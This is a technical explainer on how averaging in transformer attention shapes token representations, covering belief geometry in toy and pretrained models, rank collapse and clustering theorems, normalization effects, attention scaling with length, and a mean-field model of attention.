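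| right, right, up | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| right, right, up, left | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The same four moves in the order left, up, right, right also give (0.25, 0.25). If the weights were ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, starting from the latest move, the two walks would give (−0.31, 0.25) and (0.69, 0.13). These weights give a different point for each of the 256 possible four-step walks. Equal weights give only 25 points, one for each position the walker can reach in four moves.

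The first two rows of the table have the same average, so the model also needs the number of moves so far. Each vector that the head averages has a part that depends on its position in the text, and the average of these parts depends only on time. The researchers approximate this average by log t. Together, the average move and the time determine where the walker is.

In the trained models, opposite moves have opposite vectors, so they cancel when attention averages them equally. If the four moves had unrelated vectors, the average would depend on the share of each move, and "right, right, up, left" would give a different average from "right, up, up, down", even though both end at the same place. An untrained transformer already attends almost evenly, so training mainly has to find these opposite vectors.

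### Checking the coordinates

The researchers tested each part of this account. In one model, they split the vectors that the head averages into a part for the move and a part for time (the position in the text). The interaction between the two accounted for less than 0.002% of the variance. When they subtracted the component for position divided by time from the attention output, the remainder was almost exactly the predicted average of the time parts.

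The usual regression, which predicts coordinates from activations, can succeed even if the coordinates make up a tiny part of the activations. They therefore also fitted the reverse, predicting the activations after attention from only three numbers: the two coordinates divided by time, and log t. On positions left out of the fit, R² was between 0.84 and 0.99 across the 36 models.

This test does not show that the order of the moves has disappeared, because it uses activations averaged over all walks that reached the same place at the same time, and any differences between these walks would have canceled out. The residual stream also still contains the embedding of the latest move, which attention doesn't remove. The main evidence that the head discards the order is its nearly uniform attention.

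### From coordinates to the next move

Later parts of the model turn these coordinates into predictions, which depend on where the walk must end. After "right, right, up, left", the walker is at (1, 1) with 16 moves left. The study's formulas give the following probabilities for the next move if the walk must return to its start, or if it must end at one of two equally likely targets, (−4, 0) and (4, 0).

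| Next move | Target at the start | Two targets |
|---|---|---|
| right | 21.9% | 28.7% |
| left | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| up | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| down | 28.1% | 26.9% |

The researchers trained separate models for these two tasks and for a third with obstacles on the grid. After attention, the models' representations were very similar across tasks, with most pairs scoring between 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. The feed-forward network made the representations more task-specific. For example, the similarity between the models with one target and the single-layer models with obstacles fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

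The coordinates can contain more information than the model needs for its next prediction. The obstacles allow only moves up and down from (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), with the same probabilities at all three positions, but the representations after attention still separate them. Shai and colleagues found the same kind of extra information with their three-bit process. A model needs some of this information for later moves, but uniform averaging would preserve the position even if the model had no further use for it.

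The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single internal state. The networks predicted about as well as the transformers, and regression could recover the coordinates from their states, but the coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the states' variance. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't require the clean coordinate system, which results from how attention averages.

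All of these models are small and were trained on synthetic data with known rules. The best weights in Mess3 and the grid walks depend only on distance or are all equal, whereas the relevance of an earlier word in ordinary text depends on its content.

### Beliefs about numbers in Llama

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B on lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions resembled that distribution. Its representations followed one smooth curve when the researchers varied the mean and another when they varied the standard deviation.

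A running average could also produce these curves. The average embedding of many numbers drawn from a distribution changes smoothly as the mean or the spread changes, so the curves alone do not show that the model has inferred either.

The researchers then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, while their spread first increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The quick adjustment rules out an equal average over the whole list, in which 100 new numbers would have only 9% of the weight. An average that gives less weight to more distant numbers fits better. In such an average, when the old numbers still have 5% of the weight, the mean has already reached 680, but the standard deviation is 133 instead of 100.

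Steering gave a similar result. Moving the activations halfway along a straight line from those for 300 to those for 700 produced predictions centered on 500 but much too broad. In a running average, the halfway point represents an equal mixture of the two sets of numbers, which has a standard deviation of about 224. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

### Hidden Markov models in a prompt

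Dai and colleagues prompted 12 pretrained models, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. Unlike the small transformers, the pretrained models had to infer the rules of each process from the prompt. Their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the prompt got longer.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the exact belief could be decoded almost perfectly from layer 1 onward when the regression could use 243 principal components. The recovered triangle showed a noisy, fractal-like pattern. Activation patching tested whether the model used this information. In the earliest layers, even replacing the whole vector at a position failed to change the prediction in the expected way when the process changed slowly and its tokens were noisy. Later layers can still read the original text at all the other positions, so this failure doesn't mean that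 the model never uses the belief. Replacements in later layers did change the predictions.

Of the algorithms Dai and colleagues compared, the one whose internal quantities most strongly affected predictions adds up separate contributions from the last few tokens. This sum has the same additive form as a constrained belief, but its weights come from the prompt instead of training. The researchers conclude that the models approximate the belief with a limited window instead of carrying out exact inference, even when a longer window would improve their predictions.

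### Belief geometry in ordinary text

Testing for beliefs in ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and found 13 candidates. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

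Features can form a triangle just because each is active in a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature. Five candidates passed for points near the corners, in the interior, or both, while none of three groups of randomly chosen features passed. But a combination of features can predict better than a single feature without representing probabilities, so passing this test does not establish a belief state.

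Only one of the five also responded to steering. The corners of its triangle seemed to correspond to grammatical person, such as first-person and third-person text. Its steering score of 0.419 was not far above the best score of a random group, 0.358. Its predictive advantage also disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary evidence.

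*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids the problem of unknown states by adding a known one to generated text. Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated feature directions as it generated the text. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 102 million tokens of this text, without giving it any explicit information about the ring.

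The exact belief about the active direction was partly readable from this model, with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the eight directions, and only a small part from learning the order in which they occur.

The average representations of the eight states also formed a ring in the correct order. Jerpelea points out that leftover context could produce this ring even if the model had not learned the arrangement, because the tokens just before a switch always come from a neighboring state. This is the same effect as neighbor mixing in the graph tracing task. To rule this out, Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first switch, where no other state had appeared.

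The ring then disappeared from the first two principal components. A direct search for a circle with the states in the right order still found one, which explained 38% of the variance between the averages at layer 11. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true order fitted best, whereas in the control models it ranked near the middle. Mixing within the document cannot explain this weaker ring, so the model must have learned it in training. Jerpelea did not test whether the model uses the ring to make predictions.

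## Repeated mixing with the whole past and the collapse of representations

A single layer that averages evenly over the past can preserve useful information, such as a walker's position on a grid, but stacking many such layers removes nearly all of it. Suppose every layer replaces each token's vector with the average of itself and all its predecessors. The first token has no predecessors, so it never changes. The second becomes half itself and half the first token, and each further layer halves the share of its original vector. After four layers, the second token's vector is 1/16 its original vector and 15/16 the first token's.

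Later tokens take longer because they also average over one another. The table shows how much of the vector at each position comes from the first token.

| Position | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9999% |
| 3 | 33% | 89% | over 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.6% | over 99.9999% |

A text of 1,000 different words would end up as 1,000 near-copies of its first word. Researchers call this convergence toward one point or direction "collapse", or "rank collapse", since a matrix with identical rows has rank one. The maps of the grid show an earlier stage of this smoothing, when gradual differences between the words remain.

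A residual connection slows the collapse by adding the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. The first token's vector doubles at every layer, while the second token's own part grows only by half, so its share of the total falls by a quarter per layer. After four layers the share is 32%, compared with 6% without the residual connection, and it takes 17 layers instead of seven to fall below 1%.

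### Rank collapse in pure attention

These examples use fixed weights. In real attention the weights depend on the tokens, and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that this can make the collapse much faster. Their theorem covers networks without residual connections or feed-forward networks, in which every token can attend to every other. Let r measure how much the tokens differ, after subtracting the one vector that comes closest to all of them. Then one layer reduces r to at most

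$$r_{\text{new}} \le c\,r^3,$$

where c depends on the size of the weight matrices and the number of heads. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

The cube comes from the softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score in a row. If the tokens differ only by a small r, the part of the scores that distinguishes one receiving position from another is about r², so the weights also differ by only about r² between positions. These weights average over tokens that differ by about r, so the results differ by only about r³. The bound guarantees convergence only if c·r² is less than 1 at the start, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse in many cases outside this range.

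Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that the proof does not hold under a causal mask, because it needs every token to attend to all the others. Even when the first two tokens are almost the same, the first position attends only to itself and the second averages both vectors, so their difference only halves at each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that collapse is still exponential under any mask that lets all tokens attend, directly or through other tokens, to one common token. The causal mask qualifies because every position can attend to the first. The theorem also assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded and that the value matrices do not make the vectors grow without limit.

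Their bound is weaker for masks that allow only local attention. If each token can attend only to itself and its predecessor, the first token's vector has not reached position 34 after 32 layers.

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the token representations in all three models collapsed rapidly. The feed-forward networks didn't prevent this, but removing the connections gave them inputs very unlike those in training, so the test is weak evidence of what they do in an intact model.

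To explain why residual connections help, Dong and colleagues wrote the network's output as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer. The path that skips every layer leaves the original embedding unchanged, and paths through only a few layers mix it only a few times. They measured how well different paths performed on their own in three small six-layer models. Paths through a single layer retained much of the accuracy, while the longest paths did little better than guessing.

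### Tokens as interacting particles

Residual connections make each layer add a small change to the token vectors, so the tokens in a deep network resemble particles moving through time. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) used this analogy to study where the tokens end up if every layer has the same weights, as in ALBERT. Their model has no layer normalization, so the vectors can grow exponentially. For an identity value-output map, they proved that once this growth is divided out, each token approaches either zero or the surface of a convex solid with flat faces. In simulations, nearly all tokens gathered at the solid's corners, and there were far fewer corners than tokens.

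Several clusters can persist here because the attention scores grow with the vectors. Attention becomes so concentrated that each token follows the most extreme token in its own direction instead of the overall average. The final arrangement of the tokens also depends on the value-output map. For example, when one positive eigenvalue of the map dominates, the tokens approach at most three parallel planes.

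Layer normalization removes the growth by keeping every vector at the same length. The tokens then move on the surface of a sphere according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Bigr), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

The operation $P_i$ keeps only the movement along the sphere. The number β sets the sharpness of attention. At β = 0 all weights are equal, and a large β concentrates them on the most similar tokens. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer.

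*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys proven results about this equation. In three or more dimensions, for any sharpness and almost any starting positions, all tokens converge to a single point. The theorem assumes no mask and that the query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves a result that is more relevant to language models. With a causal mask and an identity value matrix, every token converges to the first token's starting position, for almost all initial configurations. This holds for any query and key matrices, because the proof only needs the attention weights to be positive and to vary smoothly. The first token never moves, so the second converges to a fixed point, and the proof then handles the remaining tokens one at a time.

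The identity value matrix is the stronger assumption. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that the final arrangement depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, not on the queries and keys. If a single positive eigenvalue is the largest, the tokens should split into two clusters in opposite directions. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, tokens repel one another and spread out. Some heads in the trained ALBERT model are of this repelling kind.

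### Clusters that form early and merge late

Before the tokens reach a single point, they often gather in several clusters that barely move for a long time. These clusters, called metastable, may be more relevant to real models than the final state, since a model with 32 layers stops after 32 steps. In one simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens started at random points on a circle, with β = 64 and a causal mask. By time 150 they had formed seven clusters, which were still almost in place at time 500.

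In Rigollet's account of attention without a mask, if the tokens start in well-separated groups, each group tightens within a time proportional to β. The groups then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β, because sharp attention gives distant groups almost no weight. They eventually merge in pairs, starting with the two closest. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) adds that clusters can form even when every attention weight is tiny. A cluster with a tenth of all tokens can still receive a large share of a token's attention, because its members' weights add up.

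Under a causal mask, the order of the tokens helps determine where clusters form. Karagodin and colleagues relate this to the Rényi parking problem, in which cars arrive one at a time at random places along a street and park only where there is room. A token becomes a Rényi center if it is more than a chosen distance from every earlier center, and later tokens tend to gather around these centers. In the simulation the distance was 4/√β, or half a radian. Rényi's solution gives about nine centers for this distance on the circle, and some of them merge early, which is consistent with the seven clusters.

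Karagodin and colleagues have proved only part of this account. They showed that some centers, those that start far from all earlier tokens and not just from earlier centers, barely move for a long time. They also showed that if a set of well-separated centers is held fixed, all other tokens converge to them. They have not shown that centers that are free to move stay in place long enough for the other tokens to gather around them.

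The theory also predicts an implausible number of clusters in high dimensions. On a circle, the number of cluster centers grows like √β, but in d dimensions it grows like β^((d−1)/2). With thousands of dimensions and β = 64, there would be far more centers than tokens in any text, so every token would remain on its own. The researchers suspect that the value matrix quickly confines the tokens to a few dimensions, which would bring the number down to a plausible level, but they haven't proved this.

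### Two tokens that layer normalization keeps apart

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalization has no effect on rank collapse because the value matrix can absorb it. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. Layer normalization rescales each token by a different amount, so it can't be absorbed into a value matrix that applies the same linear map to every token. They then constructed an example in which normalization prevents collapse.

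The example has two tokens in two dimensions, with a causal mask, equal attention weights and no residual connection. Suppose the value-output map sends (x, y) to (x, y + 2x), and the first token is at (0, 1), which the map leaves unchanged. Each layer averages the second token with the first, applies the map and rescales the result to length one.

| Layer | Second token | Angle to the first token |
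|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 90° |
| 1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 135° |
| 2 | (−0.53, −0.85) | 148° |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.86) | 150° |

The second token moves away from the first and comes to rest near (−0.50, −0.87). At that point, averaging with the first token adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, and the map subtracts 0.5 again. This leaves the second token at half its length, and normalization restores the full length. Without normalization, the second token's first coordinate would halve at every layer, and so would the amount the map subtracts. The first token's contribution would soon dominate, and the two tokens would meet.

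Wu and colleagues extended this to longer texts, proving that suitable weights allow resting states of every rank from one to full. Even with normalization, though, tokens collapse under a causal mask if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart. In simulations, only a small range of starting positions led to the higher-rank resting states. Wu and colleagues conclude that moving tokens freely requires feed-forward networks.

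### Sharpness, text length and speed

How fast the tokens converge is easiest to calculate if every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ. Random vectors in many dimensions come close to this, with ρ near zero. For n tokens without a mask, Rigollet gives the formula

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\bigl((n-1)\rho+1\bigr)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

Solving it for the time at which ρ rises from 0 to 0.9 shows how sharpness and text length interact.

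| Sharpness β | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 237 | 51 | 13 |

At β = 10, a token initially gives itself about 22,000 times as much weight as it gives any other token. With 100 tokens, all the others together receive less than 1% of the weight, so the tokens barely move. With 10,000, the others receive 31%, and the tokens converge within the depth of an ordinary model. The same β can therefore keep tokens apart in a short text but not in a long one.

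The position of layer normalization also affects the speed of collapse. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares six designs. The original transformer normalizes the residual stream after each attention step (Post-LN), whereas GPT and Llama models normalize only the input to attention (Pre-LN). In the Post-LN version of the toy model, the remaining difference $1 - \rho$ eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. In the Pre-LN version it shrinks only like $1/t^2$, so doubling the depth reduces it by a factor of four. The vectors in the Pre-LN residual stream keep getting longer, so each layer's output turns them by a smaller angle.

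This slowdown depends on the lengths growing in proportion to depth. In untrained models with random weights, they grow only like √t. If the toy model's vectors grew at that rate, the difference would shrink like $e^{-4\sqrt t}$, which is much faster than 1/t² in a deep network. In simulations with random weights, Post-LN still collapsed the tokens sooner than Pre-LN, as predicted.

The effect of text length suggests making attention sharper as the text grows. A token's weight on itself equals its combined weight on all others when β is about log n/(1 − ρ), where log is the natural logarithm. With ρ = 0.5, this is 13.8 for 1,000 tokens and 23.0 for 100,000. Chen, Lin and colleagues proved in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) that this value marks a sharp transition in very long texts. A single attention layer without a residual connection makes all tokens parallel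 when β is below it and leaves each token unchanged when β is above it. At the transition, a similarity of 0.5 rises to 0.8, so the tokens still exchange information without becoming the same. The result supports the logarithmic scaling already used in Alibaba's Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context.

Other analyses recommended factors that grow like √(log n) or (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the scores. The right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest one, so no single scaling law can fit every head. If all n competitors have the same score, the favored token has to outweigh all of them together, which requires log n. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score already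 rises further above most of the others as n grows, and √(log n) is enough. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a random model of the keys.

### What the theorems guarantee after 32 layers

The theorems about convergence to a single point describe infinitely deep networks, and the convergence rates they guarantee are often too slow to matter in a real one. For uniform causal attention over 1,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues' bound shrinks by only 0.1% per layer, or about 3% over 32 layers, while the actual collapse is almost complete. The bound has to cover every possible arrangement of weights, so it is a poor estimate for any particular one.

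*Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit rate for infinitely many tokens. As Rigollet presents the result, the distance from a single point eventually falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/100}$. This guarantees a 27% decrease over 32 layers, but only after a starting period that could itself last more than 32 layers. The result also requires low sharpness, because with infinitely many tokens and sharp attention, some starting arrangements never merge into one cluster.

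Researchers can test three of the toy models' predictions on real models because they apply at finite depth. Tokens should become more similar from layer to layer, they should form several groups before they form one, and longer texts should speed this up unless attention becomes sharper. The predictions that tokens reach the corners of the solid, that they meet the first token, and that long-lived clusters eventually merge apply only in the limit of infinite depth.

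### Token similarity in trained models

The prediction that token similarity rises has the most evidence. Researchers often measure this similarity as the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, which *KiteNorm* (2026) calls token alignment. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) shows that in an untrained network, causal attention raises it at every layer, while the feed-forward networks reduce it slightly. Training can lower it, but in Post-LN models the corrective signal fades exponentially as it travels back to the earlier layers, so these models can remain close to collapse.

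In a NeurIPS paper, Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of BERT on 3,000 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia. When they kept only the attention layers, the tokens collapsed under all four masks they tried, with both trained and random weights, so trained attention weights alone are not enough to prevent collapse. Adding only layer normalization to the untrained attention layers kept the tokens apart, even with 128 layers.

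However, their measure is the overall distance of the tokens from their average, so a stable value above zero rules out complete collapse but not nearly parallel tokens. For 128 unit vectors, the measure is 11.3 if they are orthogonal and still 1.1 if their average cosine similarity is 0.99.

Complete trained models show both kinds of behavior. In BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, Wu and colleagues found that the token representations kept their full rank through all layers while their cosine similarities generally rose, so the tokens occupied a narrow cone without becoming identical. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a more severe pattern in GPT-2 Medium and several image models. Even after training, a group of tokens had cosine similarities of about 1 with one another, while other tokens remained different. The two findings are compatible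 because vectors that are almost parallel can still be linearly independent, so the representations can keep their full rank.

Rigollet illustrates clustering with the trained ALBERT XLarge model, in which the cosine similarities between tokens move toward 1 across layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. ALBERT repeats one layer, so it fits the theory's assumption of fixed weights unusually well. But the model normally has 24 layers, so the measurements at layers 30 and 48 come from running it past the depth it was trained for. They show the long-run effect of its weights rather than its behavior in normal use.

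*ShiftRAG* (2026) measures larger models, namely Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the grid experiments. In all four, the covariance between different tokens generally rises with depth. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the vectors substantially use, falls or stays low in the deeper layers. Models further trained to both retrieve documents and generate text generally had higher covariance and lower effective rank than the originals, so whether training counters collapse depends on what the training rewards.

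A model can show these trends without having lost information. If every token's vector contains the same component, three times as long as the part unique to that token, all pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even if the unique parts are at right angles to each other. PCA removes the shared component, so the token representations in Llama-3.1-8B's deep layers can be very similar and still show a clear map of the grid.

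The measurements support the claim that, at the depth of real models, token representations grow more similar and lie in a narrow cone, but not that they converge to a single point. They do not establish how much of the resistance to collapse comes from training. Residual connections and layer normalization slow or stop the collapse even in untrained networks, and without them representations still collapse under trained attention.

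### Different texts with nearly the same last vector

Collapse can also happen between texts. Two texts with the same vector at the last position get the same next-token prediction. Barbero and colleagues showed in 2024 that distinct long texts can give nearly identical vectors at the last position, and that the limited precision of computer arithmetic makes this worse.

Uniform averaging shows how this happens. Suppose "apple" has the value 1, "bird" has the value 0, and a text consists of 99 apples followed by one bird. The average at the last position is 0.9900, or 0.9901 with 100 apples. Many models use a 16-bit number format whose steps are about 0.004 in this range, so both averages round to the same value. If later layers received only this average, their output would be the same for both texts. Position information or a head that attends sharply to a few tokens could preserve the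 difference. The required sharpness grows with the length of the text, as it does for clustering.

*TIDE* (2026) reports a related problem in short texts. Its experiments ran pairs of sentences that differ in a single token through a LLaMA model with one billion parameters. The distance between the model's vectors for the two differing tokens stayed close to zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. For numbers, it remained small even in those layers. *TIDE* attributes the problem to poorly trained embeddings, which rare tokens are likely to have, rather than to averaging over a long past.

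*TIDE* also argues that once the middle layers have erased such a distinction, it is permanently lost. But the rise in the last layers shows that the difference was still there after the middle layers, though small. Two such sentences are identical up to the token that differs, and a causal mask hides everything after it. If the two vectors at that position had ever become exactly equal, all later layers would have received the same input there and could not have separated them again.

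## How well mixing models predict representations of ordinary text

In a random walk, every predecessor of a word is also its neighbor in the graph, and researchers can compare the mixed representations with a graph they drew in advance. Ordinary text lacks both advantages. "The" comes before thousands of nouns, so a previous-token head often adds the same vector to "cat" as to "theorem", which reveals little about how the two words are related. A long random walk also crosses each edge about equally often in both directions, whereas "of" often precedes "the" but rarely follows it. Researchers also don't know which graph the representations of English words should resemble.

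A mixing model of ordinary text needs another source for its weights. In their September 2026 study, Adler and colleagues took the weights from the trained model by averaging each head's attention over a large collection of text.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should fix a toy model's prediction before they look at the representations they will score it against. If they can adjust the strength of the mixing afterward, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. They can also guard against overfitting by measuring the weights on some documents and scoring the prediction on others.

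The score for a mixing model's predictions should cover all dimensions, not just the two in a plot, and exclude what all the word representations have in common. After GPT-2's last layer, the average of the word representations is a vector of length 379, and a typical word lies 115 away from it. Predicting this average for every word would give a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the real representations, even though it wouldn't distinguish any two words.

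The comparison also needs a baseline without mixing, because a word's embedding and the feed-forward networks already determine much of its later representation. Errors should be reported for each layer and each kind of token, since an overall average can hide large errors in one layer or a few tokens.

Comparing attention weights directly is also a problem because many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) cites a first-token share of about 80% for typical prompts in Llama-3.1-405B and warns that keeping or dropping this token can determine the result of a comparison. Suppose one head gives the first token 80%, "apple" 15% and "bird" 5%. A second head gives them 40%, 45% and 15%, and a third gives them 80%, 5% and 15%. The first two heads favor "apple" over "bird" by three to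 one, while the third favors "bird" by the same ratio. Yet the first head's weights are closer to the third's than to the second's, because matching the third requires moving only 10 percentage points of weight and matching the second requires moving 40.

### Replacing attention with its average

In physics, a mean field replaces the many separate influences on a particle with their average. Adler and colleagues do the same for words. For each head, they measure $P_{st}$, the average share of attention that an occurrence of word s gives to all occurrences of word t. They also define a centroid $c_s$ for each word, which is its class mean over the whole collection of text. One layer then changes the centroids to

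$$m_s = c_s + \sum_h \sum_t P^{h}_{st}\, v_h(c_t), \qquad c_s^{\text{new}} = m_s + F(m_s).$$

The first sum runs over the heads. The function $v_h$ normalizes a vector and applies the head's value-output map. F is the layer's normalization and feed-forward network. If a head's average attention weights for "bird" are 50% on the first token, 30% on "the" and 20% on "bird" itself, the head adds the value vectors of these three tokens in those proportions.

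This is neighbor mixing that uses a measured table instead of the graph, along with the model's own value-output maps and feed-forward networks. It doesn't account for the possibility that a head may attend more to a word when the word has a particular meaning. It also applies each nonlinear step once, to the average vector, instead of applying it to each occurrence and averaging the results.

The calculation starts from the input embeddings and repeats the update layer by layer. It is never corrected with measured representations, so errors can build up. The researchers tracked the 1,000 most frequent tokens in each model, which fill 64% to 68% of the positions in web text. The first token has its own entry in the table, and all rarer tokens share one average vector.

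Nothing is fitted, but the table holds about 144 million averages for GPT-2's 144 heads, more than the model's roughly 124 million parameters. The experiment therefore tests whether average attention is enough to reproduce average representations, not whether a theory can predict the attention.

### Accuracy with and without mixing

The table shows the cosine similarity between predicted and measured centroids, after subtracting the average over all words. The scores are averages over words and layers.

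| Attention used in the calculation | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured averages | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| None to other words | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| The same averages for every word | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| Each word uses another word's averages | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| How often words occur within five words of each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |

A cosine of 0.907 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees, and 0.816 to about 35. In GPT-2, the similarity stays above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last.

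The second row is the baseline without mixing, in which the researchers ran each word through the model alone after the start token. GPT-2 scores 0.797 on this baseline, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on surrounding words. Mixing closes 46% to 62% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Giving every word the same averages does no better than the baseline, so the benefit depends on different words attending to different things.

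Replacing the measured attention with a graph built from counts of which words occur near each other in the text keeps only about a third of this benefit in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-2. In Qwen-3, this graph makes the prediction worse than the baseline, mainly because errors in the first layer inflate a few unusually large coordinates. Holding those coordinates at their normal values raises the score to 0.498, still slightly below the baseline of 0.521.

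Averages measured on one kind of text also help predict centroids for another. The calculation predicts GPT-2's centroids for books published before 1919 with a similarity of 0.841 using a table measured on web pages, 0.895 using a table measured on the books, and 0.745 without mixing.

Adler and colleagues restarted the calculation from the true centroids at every layer to find where the errors arose. Averaging attention and applying the value-output maps to the centroids each lowered similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer. Applying the feed-forward network to an average vector lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03. The linear toy models leave out the feed-forward networks, where averaging causes the largest error.

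### One early layer in Llama-3.2-3B

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the grid experiments, scored 0.719. The calculation failed in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the similarity fell to 0.30 by layer 2 and averaged 0.499. At one point, the predicted centroids were spread 4.9 times as widely as the real ones. However, the attention prediction was about as accurate as in the other models when it was restarted from the true centroids at each layer.

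Nearly all the error growth happens in layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero. The attention step enlarges the incoming error by only 6%, but after the feed-forward network the error is 17 times its original size. The median token's error grows by a factor of 12 and the worst by a factor of 323. Of the 50 worst cases, 43 are newlines, punctuation marks or other tokens at clause boundaries.

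The researchers tested several explanations based on these boundary tokens:

- They removed 67 newline, whitespace and punctuation tokens from the tracked vocabulary and repeated the whole analysis. The calculation still broke down, and the largest errors moved to words such as "but", "is" and "the".
- Position in the sentence did not explain the errors either. Across 77 pairs such as "The" and "the", the capitalized form was typically no worse than the lowercase one.
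- Boundary tokens do attract 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content words, but the attention a token receives does not predict how much its error grows.
- The very large coordinates that many models have are about the same size in boundary tokens as in content words, and holding them fixed did not help.

The growth comes from about 25 of the 8,192 units in the feed-forward network, which account for 95% of its nonlinear part. Small errors pass through nearly unchanged, but large ones push these units past a bend in their response. The researchers do not know why this model has units so close to the bend and the others do not.

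### Accurate averages and inaccurate single occurrences

The mean field can match every class mean and still be wrong about single occurrences, which in Arditi's random-walk plots form separate clusters depending on the preceding word. It predicts the attention of a previous-token head badly in any one text because it spreads the weight over all the words present, but these errors cancel when averaged over many texts. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their average output departs from the mean field, four previous-token heads were among those that departed least.

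Centroids also describe single occurrences less well in deeper layers. When every coordinate is weighted equally, word identity explains 90% of the variation between representations at GPT-2's input but only about 25% by the last layer. In Gemma-2, the share falls from 85% to about 15%.

A stricter test is to replace the attention heads' output with the mean field and measure the effect on predictions. The researchers did this in the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, at positions holding one of the 1,000 tracked tokens. They used a version of the mean field that rescales the average attention to the words present in a text, regardless of their order.

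For about the first 100 training steps, the substitution did not change the loss, although the models were already learning quickly. Soon afterward it began to raise the loss, and the increase grew as induction heads formed. By about 100 billion tokens of training, the substitution raised the loss by 2.5 to 2.8 nats per token in two Pythia models and in OLMo-2-7B, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct token by roughly 12 to 17. The substitution also gives each attended word its average value vector, so the increase reflects lost information about meaning as well as order.

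### Computation that depends on the particular text

The difference between a head's actual output and its mean-field prediction shows where the model responds to a particular text. Adler and colleagues measured this difference as one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over heads. In GPT-2 it was 0.46 for repeated random tokens, which require induction to predict, and 0.37 for prompts with five solved examples of a task. It was 0.29 for both ordinary text and unrepeated random tokens. A large difference can therefore just mean that the text is unlike the texts used to compute the averages.

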